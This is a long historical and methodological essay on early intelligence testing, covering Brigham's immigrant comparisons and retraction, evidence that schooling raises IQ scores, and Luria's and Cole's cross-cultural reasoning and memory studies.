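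He then offered what he called a crucial test. He compared 660 army officers who had never gone beyond the eighth grade with 13,943 native-born recruits who all had. The officers scored slightly higher on Alpha. This is good evidence that Alpha measured something besides years of schooling. It is much weaker evidence that schooling had no effect, because the army had picked these officers from a very large number of men with little education. A few hundred unusually able people can outscore a better educated group even if schooling raises everyone's score. The comparison of officers with native-born recruits also does not help explain why Italians scored lower than Englishmen.

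For that comparison, Brigham assumed that examiners would make the same proportion of errors with recruits born in Russia as with recruits born in Sweden, so that errors would cancel out between groups. In effect, he assumed measurement invariance without testing it. He could hardly have tested it with the combined scale, because the army had built that scale entirely from the scores of men born in English-speaking countries.

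Brigham's book appeared in 1923, with a foreword by Yerkes recommending it to legislators. The next year Congress passed an immigration law that sharply cut arrivals from southern and eastern Europe, and writers still disagree about whether the tests had much to do with it. *From Wikipedia* (2014), a blog post that reprints an encyclopedia entry, credits the eugenicist Harry Laughlin with using the book to great effect in the debates. SPSP, the American society for social psychologists, holds that army testing greatly helped the campaign for quotas. But the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the congressional record in the 1980s and found few references to intelligence tests. Congress had also passed its first quota law in 1921, so Brigham's book at most strengthened a movement that was already succeeding.

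### Lippmann's articles and Terman's reply

By this time writers were telling the public that the average American had a mental age of only about fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann answered them in six articles for the *New Republic*. In *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (1922), he called the claim nonsense, since an average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult. The figure came from converting army scores to Terman's scale, whose fourteen-year-old standard rested on 82 children in California. When 1.7 million soldiers failed to match a standard based on a few hundred Californians, Lippmann thought it sensible to conclude that the standard was wrong. Brigham, who disagreed with Lippmann about most things, made much the same criticism of mental age.

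Lippmann also attacked the claim that only 4.5% of Americans were of "very superior intelligence", the army's grade A. The psychologists had set the time limits so that no more than 5% of an average group could finish. He argued that with more time, the army could have had twice as many A men. The army had tried doubling the time on Alpha, and Brigham reported that the two sets of scores correlated 0.967, so he was right that the time limit hardly lowered slow workers' ranking. But the extra time did raise scores, from 8.6 to 12.5 on the analogies, for example. Lippmann was therefore right that the number of men above a fixed mark depended on the time limit.

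Lippmann argued more broadly that the tests ranked people by their success with puzzles that psychologists had guessed might require intelligence. He thought the tests had served the army well as a quick way to sort recruits, but that no one had shown they measured something fixed by heredity. In a later article he added that by the time a psychologist met a child, the child had already received several years of training at home, and a test could not separate the effects of that training from what the child was born with. Binet had reached much the same view after comparing rich and poor children.

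Terman replied in the *New Republic* in December 1922 with "The Great Conspiracy", an article made up mostly of ridicule. He compared Lippmann to people who rejected evolution or believed that the earth was flat, and declined to debate the validity of the tests with a layman. He joked that if the nursery mattered so much, psychologists should hurry to study how different kinds of baby talk and makes of safety pin affected IQ. He also considered it established that children of successful parents had, on average, better natural endowment than children of labourers.

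That last conclusion was the one in dispute, and Terman gave readers little reason to accept it beyond the authority of his profession. His impatience with Lippmann's claim that the tests might not measure intelligence at all is easier to understand, since the results agreed reasonably well with teachers' and officers' judgments. But that agreement fit Lippmann's view of the causes as well as it fit Terman's. The joke about baby talk looks worse now, because researchers later made a serious study of how parents talk to young children.

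### Comparisons between states

William Bagley, a professor at Teachers College in New York, used the army's tables to examine whether the tests measured inborn ability. If they did, the quality of a state's schools should have had little to do with its recruits' scores. Bagley found that the states with the best schools when the recruits were children tended to have the highest scores. He also noted that black recruits from some northern states had scored higher than white recruits from some southern ones.

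White recruits from Mississippi, Kentucky and Arkansas had median Alpha scores between 41 and 42, while black recruits from New York, Illinois and Ohio had medians of about 45, 47 and 50. Horace Mann Bond, a young black educator who directed the education department at Langston University in Oklahoma, used these comparisons against Brigham in 1924. In a review reprinted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, he wrote that the tests had often "degenerated into funds for propaganda and encouragement for prejudice." He wanted every black student to learn in detail how psychologists made and used the tests.

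Defenders of the hereditary view answered that the most intelligent black southerners had moved north. Such migration could explain why black northerners outscored black southerners, but not why they outscored white southerners, who were mostly of British descent and whom Brigham's theory placed near the top. Bad schools in the South explained both results. However, only men who could read took Alpha, which excluded a large share of black recruits in the South and a smaller but considerable share of white ones. The comparison shows that the racial ranking was not the same everywhere, but not how much of the difference came from schooling.

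The anthropologist Franz Boas disputed Brigham's inference that Italians who had come twenty years earlier were of better hereditary quality than recent arrivals, according to JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. The recruits' ages support his objection. Most drafted men were in their twenties or barely over thirty, so those who had lived in America for more than 20 years had come as children, and many must have gone to American schools. Brigham was therefore comparing men who had grown up partly in America with men who had grown up in Italy.

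Other psychologists found that scores depended heavily on the choice of test. Rudolf Pintner gave schoolchildren one test in English and one that used no language. The foreign children scored lower than the Americans on the English test but equally well on the other.

### Brigham's retraction

In 1930 Brigham withdrew his own conclusions in a *Psychological Review* article that reviewed the studies of immigrant groups. One of his two main reasons came from newer statistical work, which had convinced him that the parts of the army tests measured different abilities, so their total had no clear meaning. Two men could reach the same score, one through arithmetic and the other through vocabulary. Combining the Alpha and Beta tests into a single scale made the problem worse.

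His other reason was language. He wrote that psychologists should use tests in English to compare only people who had had an equal chance to learn English. He called his own study one of the most pretentious of the racial comparisons and said it was "without foundation".

The argument from language has lasted better than the argument against combining subtests. Psychologists still add different subtests into one IQ, and the general factor gives them some reason to. But no statistical method can make a comparison valid when only one group grew up speaking the language of the test. Brigham concluded that his data could not show whether the groups were equal in ability, as Lippmann, Bond and Boas had argued. By then the immigration law had been in force for six years.

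### Gould's attack on the Beta and a later defence

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that it was "ludicrous" to think that Beta, the test meant to avoid the problem of language, measured anything deserving the name of intelligence. Recruits who had perhaps never held a pencil had to work at speed in crowded rooms, following mimed instructions. They had to know that a picture of a tennis court lacked its net and that a phonograph lacked its horn. Gould gave Beta to 53 of his students at Harvard, and some of them missed the horn. Most could not finish three of the seven parts in time, and six or so earned only a C.

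Warne and colleagues checked these criticisms against the original reports and found several exaggerated. Gould had written of vast numbers of zero scores, but on average only about 5% of men scored zero on each part of Beta. That figure comes from a group who could also read well enough to take Alpha. Among all Beta recruits, only 4% got fewer than 10 of the 118 points. Warne and colleagues also estimated that 60 to 65% of the men who took Beta were born in America. Gould had quoted an officer at Camp Hancock in Georgia who distrusted the results because men at the back could not hear, but he did not mention that the other 13 officers who reported from the camp were favourable.

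They answered his complaint about the time limits by explaining that the psychologists had begun with longer limits and shortened them because literate men found Beta too easy and scored higher on it than on Alpha. This is a good practical reason, but it means that the army set the difficulty of its test for illiterate men partly by how literate men performed.

The study then repeated Gould's experiment with 205 psychology students at a university in Utah that admits all applicants. Their average score was 88.7, or a C+ by the army's grades. Beta scores correlated 0.38 with the students' reported results on the ACT, a college admissions test, and 0.14 with their reported college grades. A statistical model with a single general ability fitted scores on the test's seven parts about as well as one that separated the tasks with written numbers from the rest. Warne and colleagues took this as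 evidence that unfamiliar numerals had not spoiled the test. They registered their analyses in advance because they were aware of their own bias in the test's favour.

These results are enough to reject Gould's strongest claim, especially alongside the army's own data, in which Beta correlated 0.81 with Alpha and 0.73 with Terman's revision of the Binet scale. But the modern evidence is thin. The overall reliability of the scores, a measure of how well the parts of a test agree, was only 0.49 out of a possible 1. Students in Utah have also spent at least twelve years with pencils, pictures and timed tests. Their results show that Beta can rank people who share that experience, but not that a Polish farmhand and a Harvard-bound New Yorker of equal ability would have had the same chance of a given score in 1918.

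The study also compares recruits with similar schooling, which bears more directly on this question. Among white recruits with an eighth-grade education, the foreign-born scored only 1.9 points below the native-born on Beta, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Among those with a fourth-grade education, the foreign-born scored slightly higher on both Alpha and Beta. Warne and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that immigrants had understood the mimed instructions. The figures also count against Brigham's 1923 argument, because a difference he had attributed to inheritance nearly disappears among men with the same number of years of schooling. The comparison is imperfect, since a year in a Calabrian village school was not equivalent to a year of school in Boston, and the immigrants who took Alpha had already learned to read English.

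## Children who missed school, and what schooling does to scores

The army's figures could not show whether schooling had raised scores or more able boys had stayed at school longer. A better comparison would use children who missed school for reasons unrelated to their ability.

Brigham had noticed the problem before he worked for the army. In his doctoral thesis, *Variable Factors in the Binet Tests* (1917), he pointed out that a scale made of questions on geography, spelling and history would also give every child an "age", but that this age would depend mostly on how much the child had been taught. Binet believed that children improved on his tasks mainly because their intelligence grew, but Brigham thought training might play a larger part than Binet allowed. Specialists who met in Buffalo in 1913 to discuss Binet's scale could only report that the evidence on schooling was "conflicting"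 and ask for more.

### Canal boats and caravans

Some of the best early evidence came from English families who lived on canal boats and moved with their cargoes. Their children could rarely attend one school for long. Hansard (1921), the record of the British parliament, includes a question from a member named Briant. He cited a statement that 186 of 1,015 school-age children on the boats had never been to school and another 497 had received practically no education. Together, these groups made up about two thirds of the children. The minister had not seen the statement, but he agreed that there were about 1,000 school-age children on the boats.

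Hugh Gordon, a school inspector for the Board of Education, tested some of them. In *Mental and scholastic tests among retarded children*, Gordon (1923) presented his work as a study of how schooling affects scores on different tests. He also tested Gypsy children, physically disabled children and slow pupils in ordinary schools. He used the Stanford revision of Binet's scale for the two travelling groups.

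| Group | Children tested | Share of possible school time attended | Average IQ | Correlation of IQ with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal boat | 76 | about 5% | 69.6 | −0.76 |
| Gypsy | 82 | about 35% | 74.5 | −0.43 |

The averages are low, but the last column shows a large difference by age. Canal-boat children aged four to six had an average IQ of about 90, not far below the norm, but the oldest group, aged 12 and over, averaged about 60.

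This does not mean the children were losing ability. A five-year-old with an IQ of 90 has a mental age of 4.5, and a twelve-year-old with an IQ of 60 has a mental age of 7.2. The older child can do a good deal more than the younger. But ordinary children gain seven years of mental age between five and twelve, and these two differ by only 2.7, so the older child's IQ is lower.

Gordon found the same fall within families, where the youngest child tended to have the highest IQ and the eldest the lowest. Siblings have, on average, equally favourable genes. If the boat people had simply inherited low intelligence, their youngest children should have scored as badly as their eldest. Gordon concluded that tests of this kind did not measure native ability independently of schooling.

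His evidence has gaps. He compared siblings of different ages at about the same time rather than following each child over the years. Some families could have sent their quicker children ashore to live with relatives and go to school, so the older children still on the boats would tend to be the slower ones. Life on a boat also cut children off from playmates, shops and books, so they lacked more than lessons. Still, the fall was less steep among the Gypsy children, who had attended school more, as one would expect if lessons mattered.

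The canal-boat children scored closer to average on performance tests, in which a child fits shapes into a board or puts a picture together. This fits the idea that school raises verbal scores most, though children who help work a boat through locks may also get unusual practice handling objects.

A year later, the Board of Education's *Psychological Tests of Educable Capacity* (1924) reported what witnesses had told a government advisory committee. Most of the witnesses it quoted believed that intelligence tests measured inborn ability and required only a minimum of shared experience. They thought canal-boat children were among the few who lacked that minimum, and suggested using performance tests or the army Beta instead. But the committee also recorded that the Stanford scale assumed a child had spent part of every year since the age of seven in an elementary classroom, and that examiners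 should make some allowance for long absences. Most of its witnesses thought that educational opportunity affected a Binet score more than anything except the child's intelligence and age.

The committee did not work out how large the allowance should be. Even moderate absence probably lowers scores. If a child who misses 95% of lessons can fall 30 or 40 points behind, one who misses 15% through illness might fall a few points behind, and an examiner who saw only the score would mistake that gap for a difference in ability.

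### Burt's equation

Cyril Burt, the London psychologist who had revised Binet's scale, tried to measure how much of a child's score came from schooling. He had arranged the tests using results from about 3,000 London children. In *Mental and Scholastic Tests*, a reviewer who signed as L. G. F. counted 34 tests, out of 65, that Burt had to assign to a different age than Binet had.

Burt then took three other facts about each child: attainment in school subjects, the result of a reasoning test he had devised, and actual age. He expressed all of them in years and calculated the combination that best predicted the child's mental age on the Binet scale. In his book of 1921 he gave it as

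B = 0.54 S + 0.33 I + 0.11 A

where B is the Binet mental age, S the level of schoolwork, I the level of reasoning and A the child's age.

Ruth and Tom are hypothetical ten-year-olds. Ruth does schoolwork like a typical eight-year-old but reasons like a typical twelve-year-old. The equation predicts a Binet mental age of 0.54 × 8 + 0.33 × 12 + 0.11 × 10 = 9.4 for her. Tom does schoolwork like a twelve-year-old but reasons like an eight-year-old, and his predicted mental age is 10.2. Tom's better schooling would therefore give him the higher score on a test meant to measure intelligence, even though Ruth reasons better.

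Burt concluded that school attainment accounted for over half of a Binet result, intellectual development for a third and age for a ninth. Critics of testing gladly repeated these fractions, which do not follow from his equation.

The American psychologists Burks and Kelley (1928), in *Statistical Hazards in Nature-Nurture Investigations*, explained why by comparing Burt's result with one from the educational researcher Stuart Courtis. Courtis had reversed the prediction, using mental age and other measures to predict school attainment, and concluded that intelligence determined nearly 90% of a pupil's achievement. Burt and Courtis had very similar data, but each had assumed at the start which quantity was the cause, and their calculations could not show whether that assumption was right.

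An invented case shows how far this can go. Suppose that schooling has no effect whatever on Binet scores. Children differ in ability, with a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). A child's schoolwork equals ability plus a random error with a variance of 0.5. The reasoning test, being short, has a larger error, with a variance of 1. The Binet score is ability plus some error of its own. The best prediction of the Binet score is then

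B = 0.50 S + 0.25 I

when each quantity is measured from its average. This looks much like Burt's equation, and schoolwork has twice the weight of reasoning. Yet schooling has done nothing here. Schoolwork gets the larger weight only because it is the more accurate sign of ability. Burt's numbers are therefore compatible with a large effect of schooling and with none.

The fractions would be doubtful even if the causes were known. Burks and Kelley built an example in which a total depends on six equal, unrelated ingredients. One measure contains one ingredient, a second contains two and a third contains three, so their true shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The standardised weights in the prediction equation are 0.41, 0.58 and 0.71. Reading these as shares would give the first measure about 24% of the total instead of 17%. In this simple case, squaring the weights gives the true shares.

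Correcting test scores for education raises a related problem. Burks (1926), in *On the inadequacy of the partial and multiple correlation technique*, warned that holding a variable constant distorts the result if that variable is itself an effect of what the researcher is studying. A researcher might try to remove the influence of education by comparing only adults with ten years of schooling. If ability helps people stay in school, the bright adults in this group are those whom something else, such as poverty, forced out early. The comparison removes some of the differences in ability along with the differences in schooling.

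Burt held that intelligence was largely inborn and that Binet's scale measured school knowledge along with it. He did not think he had shown intelligence to be a product of school. In his evidence to the Board of Education's committee, he described intelligence as a single complex quality and by far the most important part of a child's general capacity for education. L. G. F. reports that Burt found IQ varied little even in favourable surroundings. His remedy was a test that required more reasoning and less school knowledge.

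### Black children who moved to New York

Black families were leaving the southern United States in large numbers, and their children moved from poor segregated schools to much better funded ones, which gave researchers another way to study the effect of schooling. Defenders of the hereditary view had explained the high scores of northern black recruits by supposing that the most intelligent families had moved north. Otto Klineberg, a psychologist at Columbia University, examined this explanation in *Negro Intelligence and Selective Migration* (1935).

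Klineberg and his students tested about 3,000 black schoolchildren aged ten and twelve in New York. If only the abler families had come, a child who had just arrived should have scored about as well as one who had been there for years. Results on the National Intelligence Test, a written test for groups that descended from the Army Alpha, were quite different:

| Years in New York | Children | Average points |
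|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 150 | 72 |
| 3 to 4 | 125 | 76 |
| 5 to 6 | 136 | 84 |
| 7 to 8 | 112 | 90 |
| 9 to 11 | 157 | 94 |
| Born in the North | 1,017 | 92 |

Ten-year-old girls who had lived in the city for less than a year had an average Stanford-Binet IQ of 81. Those who had lived there for more than four years averaged 87, the same as girls born in the North. The pattern was less clear on performance tests, as Gordon's results would suggest.

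Klineberg also checked migrants' old school records in several southern cities. Their marks had been about as good as those of classmates who stayed. School marks are a rough guide to ability, but these do not support the idea that the ablest children had moved north.

Klineberg's figures, like the army's on immigrants, could not separate the effect of time spent in the new place from that of date of arrival. Everett Lee solved this in 1951 by using the records of black children in Philadelphia who had taken tests several times during their schooling. Southern-born children who entered first grade there had an average IQ of 86.5, which rose to 92.8 by ninth grade. The average for Philadelphia-born children who had not been to kindergarten rose only from 92.1 to 93.7 over the same years, so practice at taking tests cannot explain much of the newcomers' gain.

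The remaining gain of almost five points must have come from something in the new surroundings. School is the most likely cause, but the families also had new housing, work and doctors, and heard different speech on the street.

### Birthdays, laws and test dates

To isolate the effect of schooling on scores, researchers need something that changes only how long children spend in class. Since the 1980s they have found several natural experiments of this kind.

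Birthday cut-offs for starting school help researchers separate the effects of schooling from those of age. In *Age versus schooling effects on intelligence development* (1989), Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen used test results from about 11,000 pupils in Jerusalem's Hebrew-language state schools. Two children born a few weeks apart, on either side of the cut-off date, are almost the same age, but one has had an extra year of school. Within a grade, the oldest and youngest pupils differ in age by almost a year but have had the same amount of schooling.

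If the oldest fifth graders score 1 point more than the youngest, and the youngest sixth graders score 2 points more than the oldest fifth graders, then a child gains 3 points over a full year, 1 from getting older and 2 from being at school. In the real results, as the education writer David Didau summarises them, a year of schooling raised scores about twice as much as a year of age. Schooling raised nonverbal scores too, though less than verbal ones.

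This design has a weak point near the cut-off, because parents or teachers may hold back a slow child who is only just old enough to start. The design also measures children while they are still being taught, so a sixth-grader may be ahead of a fifth-grader for a year and then lose the lead when the younger child reaches the same lesson.

Researchers can use a change in the law to study the longer-term effects of schooling. Norway added two years to compulsory schooling during the 1960s, with municipalities making the change in different years (Medical Xpress, 2018). In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (2012), Christian Brinch and Taryn Ann Galloway compared young men from the same places before and after the change, using their scores on a test the Norwegian military gave them at about 19.

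Many boys already stayed on voluntarily, so the reform raised average schooling by only about 0.16 of a year. It raised average IQ by about 0.6 points. If the whole gain came from the extra schooling, each added year raised IQ by 0.6 / 0.16, or about 3.7 points. This estimate applies to boys who would otherwise have left early. Students who already planned to go to university might have gained less. The military combined tests of arithmetic, word meaning and shapes into one score, so we cannot tell from this study whether the gain was mainly verbal.

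Sweden's military tested nearly every man at about 18, and each man's test date was close to random after accounting for factors such as his birthday and home district. Some men had therefore had more days of school than others of the same age when they were tested. In *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (2015), Magnus Carlsson, Gordon Dahl and colleagues used these differences to measure how school affected scores. Ten extra days of school raised scores on tests of synonyms and technical knowledge by about 1% of a standard deviation, while ten extra days of holiday or weekend had almost no effect on them. Extra school days had no effect on scores in the logic and spatial reasoning tests.

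One per cent of a standard deviation is 0.15 of an IQ point. If that gain for every ten days of school built up evenly over a school year of about 180 days, it would add 2.7 points to the two tests of knowledge and nothing to the two tests of reasoning. This is the sharpest split between crystallised and fluid ability in any of these studies, but it comes from a few weeks of teaching near the end of secondary school. Young children, who are still learning to sit still and follow a written sequence, may gain in other ways.

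Researchers have also compared people who had similar scores as children but stayed at school for different lengths of time. An early example is Kjell Härnqvist's 1968 study of 4,616 Swedish men. Those who left school sooner had lower scores at 18 than those who stayed on, even when their IQs at 13 and their family backgrounds had been similar. The method is easy to use but less convincing than the others, because boys who stay at school may be more ambitious than boys who leave with the same score, or may already be improving faster.

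Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined the results of all three methods. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) covers 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people.

| Method | Average gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| Comparing people with similar earlier scores | 1.2 IQ points |
| Changes in compulsory schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| Birthday rules for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |
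| All methods together | 3.4 IQ points |

The estimates differ by a factor of four, and the overall average depends on how many studies used each method. The birthday studies may give the largest figure because they test children during or just after the extra year. The other two methods mostly measure the gain that remains in adulthood, so one or two points a year may be the better estimate for adults. But all three averages are above zero, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found gains in every broad class of test they examined and in people tested late in life.

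A canal-boat child of 12 had missed most of seven years of school. At 3.4 points a year, that would lower a score by roughly 24 points, more than half of the 40 points by which Gordon's oldest group fell below 100. Nobody knows whether the gains add up this way. The seventh year of school may raise scores less than the first, and modern estimates come from children who missed one year rather than nearly all of their schooling.

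Psychologists have long used the similarity of identical twins who grew up apart as evidence that genes strongly influence IQ. Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant, in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart are significantly influenced by educational differences* (2025), collected published scores for 87 such pairs and sorted them by how alike the twins' educations had been. Pairs with similar schooling differed by an average of about 6 IQ points, and pairs with very different schooling by about 15. Two unrelated people picked at random differ by about 17 on average.

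The result is striking but uncertain, because only ten pairs of twins had very different schooling. An early illness could also have lowered one twin's ability and shortened that twin's education. The studies of laws and birthdays are much less prone to this kind of error.

### General ability or particular skills

There is now little serious doubt that schooling raises IQ scores, but researchers disagree about whether it also raises intelligence. Richard Nisbett took the strong view in American Educator (2013) that interventions including school affect intelligence itself at every stage up to college and beyond. Others think school teaches separate skills that intelligence tests happen to include.

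The two views predict different patterns of gains. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor and a test of copying symbols has a loading of 0.4. If schooling raises general ability by half a standard deviation, vocabulary scores should rise by 0.4 of a standard deviation and symbol-copying scores by 0.2. If schooling improves particular skills instead, the gains need not be proportional to the loadings. Vocabulary scores might rise a great deal while scores on another test with an equally high loading stay the same.

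Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015), with data on 1,091 Scots born in 1936 who had taken an intelligence test at school at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. They compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected later scores only through general ability. In the second, it affected both general ability and some individual tests, and in the third, only individual tests. After allowing for the scores at 11, the third model fitted best. People with more education did better on certain tests, but the pattern did not look like a rise in general ability.

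This agrees well with the results for Swedish conscripts, whose extra days at school improved their knowledge of words and machines but did not change their reasoning. It fits less well with the results from Jerusalem, where schooling raised nonverbal scores as well. Schools could raise scores on every broad class of test by teaching many separate skills, such as understanding new words, reading diagrams and working against the clock, so the finding that all of them improve does not settle the question.

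The Scottish study also has limits. It did not assign its members to more or less schooling, and one test at 11 cannot measure every difference between future graduates and future apprentices. Almost sixty years passed between the two measurements, so a boost to general ability in the teens could have faded by 70 while a larger vocabulary lasted. A better study would give a full set of subtests to people on either side of a change in the schooling law, soon after they left school and again decades later. The Norwegian records cannot be used this way because they hold only a combined score.

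Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Stephen Ceci reviewed the earlier evidence in *How much does schooling influence general intelligence and its cognitive components?* (1991) and argued that school develops the mental processes on which most IQ tests depend. If a pupil learns to hold a problem in mind and sort things by abstract rules, one psychologist may call that a set of skills and another may call it intelligence. Psychologists also disagree about the facts. If a girl leaves a canal boat at twelve and gains ten IQ points after three years in a classroom, they still dispute whether she would do better than before on a problem unlike any in her lessons.

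## Reasoning tests with unschooled adults in Uzbekistan and Liberia

A test score does not show why a person got a question wrong. The person may lack an ability, or may have it and not apply it in a test. In the 1930s, and again in the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists gave test-like tasks to adults who had grown up outside Western schooling and asked them to explain their answers. The adults often had sensible reasons for answers that an ordinary examiner would have marked wrong.

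### Luria's expeditions

The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Uzbekistan and the mountains of neighbouring Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932. He planned them with his colleague Lev Vygotsky, who was too ill with tuberculosis to go. Both believed that a society's history shapes how its members reason as well as what they know. The Soviet government was merging peasant farms into collectives and opening schools in villages where almost nobody could read, so Luria hoped to see people's thinking change along with their way of life.

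Luria, in his memoir *The Making of Mind*, describes five groups:

| Group | Education | Way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Women in remote villages | Illiterate | Secluded, with no part in modern social activities |
| Peasants in remote villages | Illiterate | Farmed on their own |
| Women training to teach kindergarten | Short courses, usually no earlier schooling | Preparing for a new occupation |
| Collective-farm workers and young people | Short courses, many barely literate | Ran farms, planned production, led work teams |
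| Women at a teachers' school | Two or three years of study | Preparing to teach |

Luria used no standard intelligence tests because, as he explains in *Cognitive Development* (1974), tests developed in other cultures had repeatedly failed in the villages. His team instead held long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, and worked in the tasks as riddles. Even a brief session took half a day. The examiner argued with each answer, often by mentioning another man who had answered differently, while an assistant nearby took notes.

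### A hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet

In one task, the examiner showed drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which were alike. The expected answer leaves out the log, because the other three are tools. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant, kept all four together, reasoning that a man with a saw and a hatchet needs something to cut. When the examiner said that another man had chosen only the three tools, Rakmat guessed that the man had plenty of firewood.

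When he was shown three wheels and a pair of pliers, he agreed that they did not look alike and that no single word covered them, but he still wanted to keep the pliers there for tightening the wheels. He understood the examiner's principle but thought it a poor reason for separating things that people use together. Other villagers said that anyone who sorted things the examiner's way was stupid.

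Luria thought the difference extended to the meanings of words. When he asked three villagers whether a log was a tool, they said yes, because people make handles from logs. One explained that they called everything they needed a tool. Luria took this as a sign of concrete thinking. But if people in the village used the word that way, the log did belong with the hammer, and the villagers were sorting correctly by a category the examiner did not share.

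People with a year or two of schooling sorted by category. Given a glass, a saucepan, spectacles and a bottle, they grouped the glass, spectacles and bottle because all three were made of glass. Sirker's *Why Look Beyond The Given Information* says the examiners had seen the spectacles as the odd one out and the other three as cooking vessels. Luria still treated the answer as abstract because it rested on a shared property. A multiple-choice test with one correct answer would have marked both this answer and Rakmat's wrong.

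In his memoir, Luria writes that illiterate villagers usually used practical grouping, people who had taken short courses mixed it with sorting by category, and the somewhat better educated sorted by category. He gives no counts by group, so readers cannot tell how many people in each were exceptions.

### White bears in the far north

Luria also used syllogisms, problems in which a conclusion follows from a general statement and a particular one. In the best-known example, he told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are.

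A 37-year-old villager answered that there were different sorts of bears and he had seen only a black one. When the examiner pressed him, he said, "We always speak only of what we see." He would believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear, but he would not vouch for it himself. A young Uzbek who was listening then gave the expected answer, which people with some schooling gave at once.

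Illiterate villagers did better when the subject was familiar. The examiner told them that cotton grows where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow in England. Some at first refused to say because they had never been there. After a long discussion, they conceded that, going by the examiner's words, it could not. They may have been relying partly on what they knew about cotton.

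Luria concluded that these villagers reasoned well about matters that directly concerned them but had not learned to use syllogisms to reach new conclusions. In his view, they distrusted premises from outside their own experience and did not treat a statement about "all bears" as a general rule, so they heard three separate statements instead of one problem. James Flynn later used these interviews to help explain the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, as Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* recounts.

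A person can distrust a premise and still reason logically. The villager's own general rule was that a man should speak only about what he has seen. He had not seen the bears of Novaya Zemlya, so he would not say what colour they were. A miller whom Sirker quotes could draw the conclusion but was reluctant to assert it. He first said he did not know, then reasoned "To judge from the place, they should be white", and then objected that he had never been there.

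The third obstacle is better evidence for Luria's view. He had people repeat each problem before he asked for an answer. One problem began with the statement that precious metals do not rust. One person repeated this as a question, and another said that precious metals do rust. People who do not retain a premise cannot reason from it, even if they trust the examiner.

### Why Luria waited, and what his comparison lacked

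Luria described his results in Moscow soon after the expeditions, but his book did not appear until 1974. In his *Foreword* to the English translation, the American psychologist Michael Cole (1976) explains that critics took the findings as an insult to the people Luria had studied. Luria had stressed how quickly villagers learned new ways of thinking, but this implied that their old ways were worse, and the place of national minorities in Soviet life was a sensitive subject. According to *Vygotsky, Luria, and Cross-Cultural Research in the Soviet Union*, earlier Soviet researchers had used similar methods and reached similar conclusions, and leading scientists and ideologists grew increasingly suspicious of such comparisons. By the 1970s, people were more willing to discuss group differences.

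The main scientific weakness is that the groups differed in much more than schooling. Farm leaders planned harvests, divided up labour and talked with people outside their families, while the secluded women did none of this. Luria expected new kinds of work, as well as lessons, to change people's thinking, so the mixture suited his theory, but it makes his results weak evidence about schools in particular. In an easier task, secluded women named drawings of circles and triangles after objects such as plates and tents, while students at the teachers' school almost always used geometric names. Luria writes that geometric names became predominant as people gained experience of literacy classes or collective farming, though Sirker reports that farm activists and women on the kindergarten courses still mostly named objects. Both accounts place these groups between the secluded women and the students,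 but the activists had taken short courses as well as new jobs, so the task cannot show which of the two had changed their answers.

People had also not entered Luria's groups by chance. A villager who enjoyed abstract argument may have been more likely to become a farm leader or apply to a teachers' school. Brigham's comparison of army officers with recruits had the same flaw. Testing the same people before and after they took a course would have removed much of the doubt, but Luria did not do this.

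Luria had predicted that the illiterate groups would be unable to sort by abstract categories, and an examiner who expects a result can steer an open-ended interview towards it. Villagers may also have been careful about what they said to visitors from Moscow while the government was reorganising their farms. These are stronger reasons to doubt the size of the differences between groups than to doubt the replies. The replies remain valuable because few examiners have recorded people's reasons in such detail.

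Cole disagreed with Luria's interpretation. Vygotsky had found that young children group things that occur in the same situation, such as a table, a plate and a knife at a meal, and that adolescents group things by category. Luria saw a similar progression from illiterate peasants to students. Cole doubted that a theory of how children develop could explain differences between adults in different societies. He thought the students were applying ways of thinking they already had to a new kind of problem.

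### Word lists among the Kpelle

Cole had reached this view in Liberia, where he worked with John Gay, Joseph Glick and Donald Sharp among the Kpelle, many of whom were rice farmers. Their work on memory, described in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971), started from an observation by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had heard that the Swazi of southern Africa had marvellous memories, but he found that a Swazi boy remembered a spoken message only about as well as an English child would. A cowherd, however, recalled the details of the previous year's cattle sales almost perfectly, although he had played only a small part in them.

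The American team wanted to know what produces good memory on a test. An examiner read out twenty familiar words from categories such as tools and clothing, in mixed order, and the listener repeated as many as possible. They went through the list five times. Kpelle children and adults recalled about seven words at first and about nine by the end, and they did not group the words by category. American pupils started at a similar level, but all except the youngest improved more. American college students recalled almost every word by the second attempt. Taken at face value, the results would mean that Kpelle adults remember as well as an American third grader.

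Cole and his colleagues tested several explanations for the Kpelle's poor recall of word lists. To test whether motivation was the problem, they offered some nonliterate adults up to 25 cents extra for a good performance, when a full day's work paid 50 to 75 cents. It made no difference. Showing objects instead of saying words helped only slightly, and a few years of primary school had little effect. Kpelle high-school students, however, recalled far more than nonliterate people of the same age. When both groups heard the list fifteen times in one experiment, the students kept improving, while the others gained nothing after the third attempt.

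Changing the task improved recall much more than changing the reward did. When nonliterate Kpelle sorted the items into cups, they recalled many more of them and grouped them by category, much as literate people did. The researchers suspected that the cups reminded people of what went with them. If so, nonliterate adults already had the categories and could use them to remember, but did so only when something in the task prompted them.

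The evidence that such prompts help memory is not entirely secure. In a related experiment chairs served as the reminders, but *Studies of memory in culture* reports that several later attempts, using smaller objects laid out on a grid, failed to reproduce the benefit. Because these attempts changed both the materials and the setting, they do not show that the original result was due to chance, but they cast doubt on the idea that any marked location will jog a person's memory.

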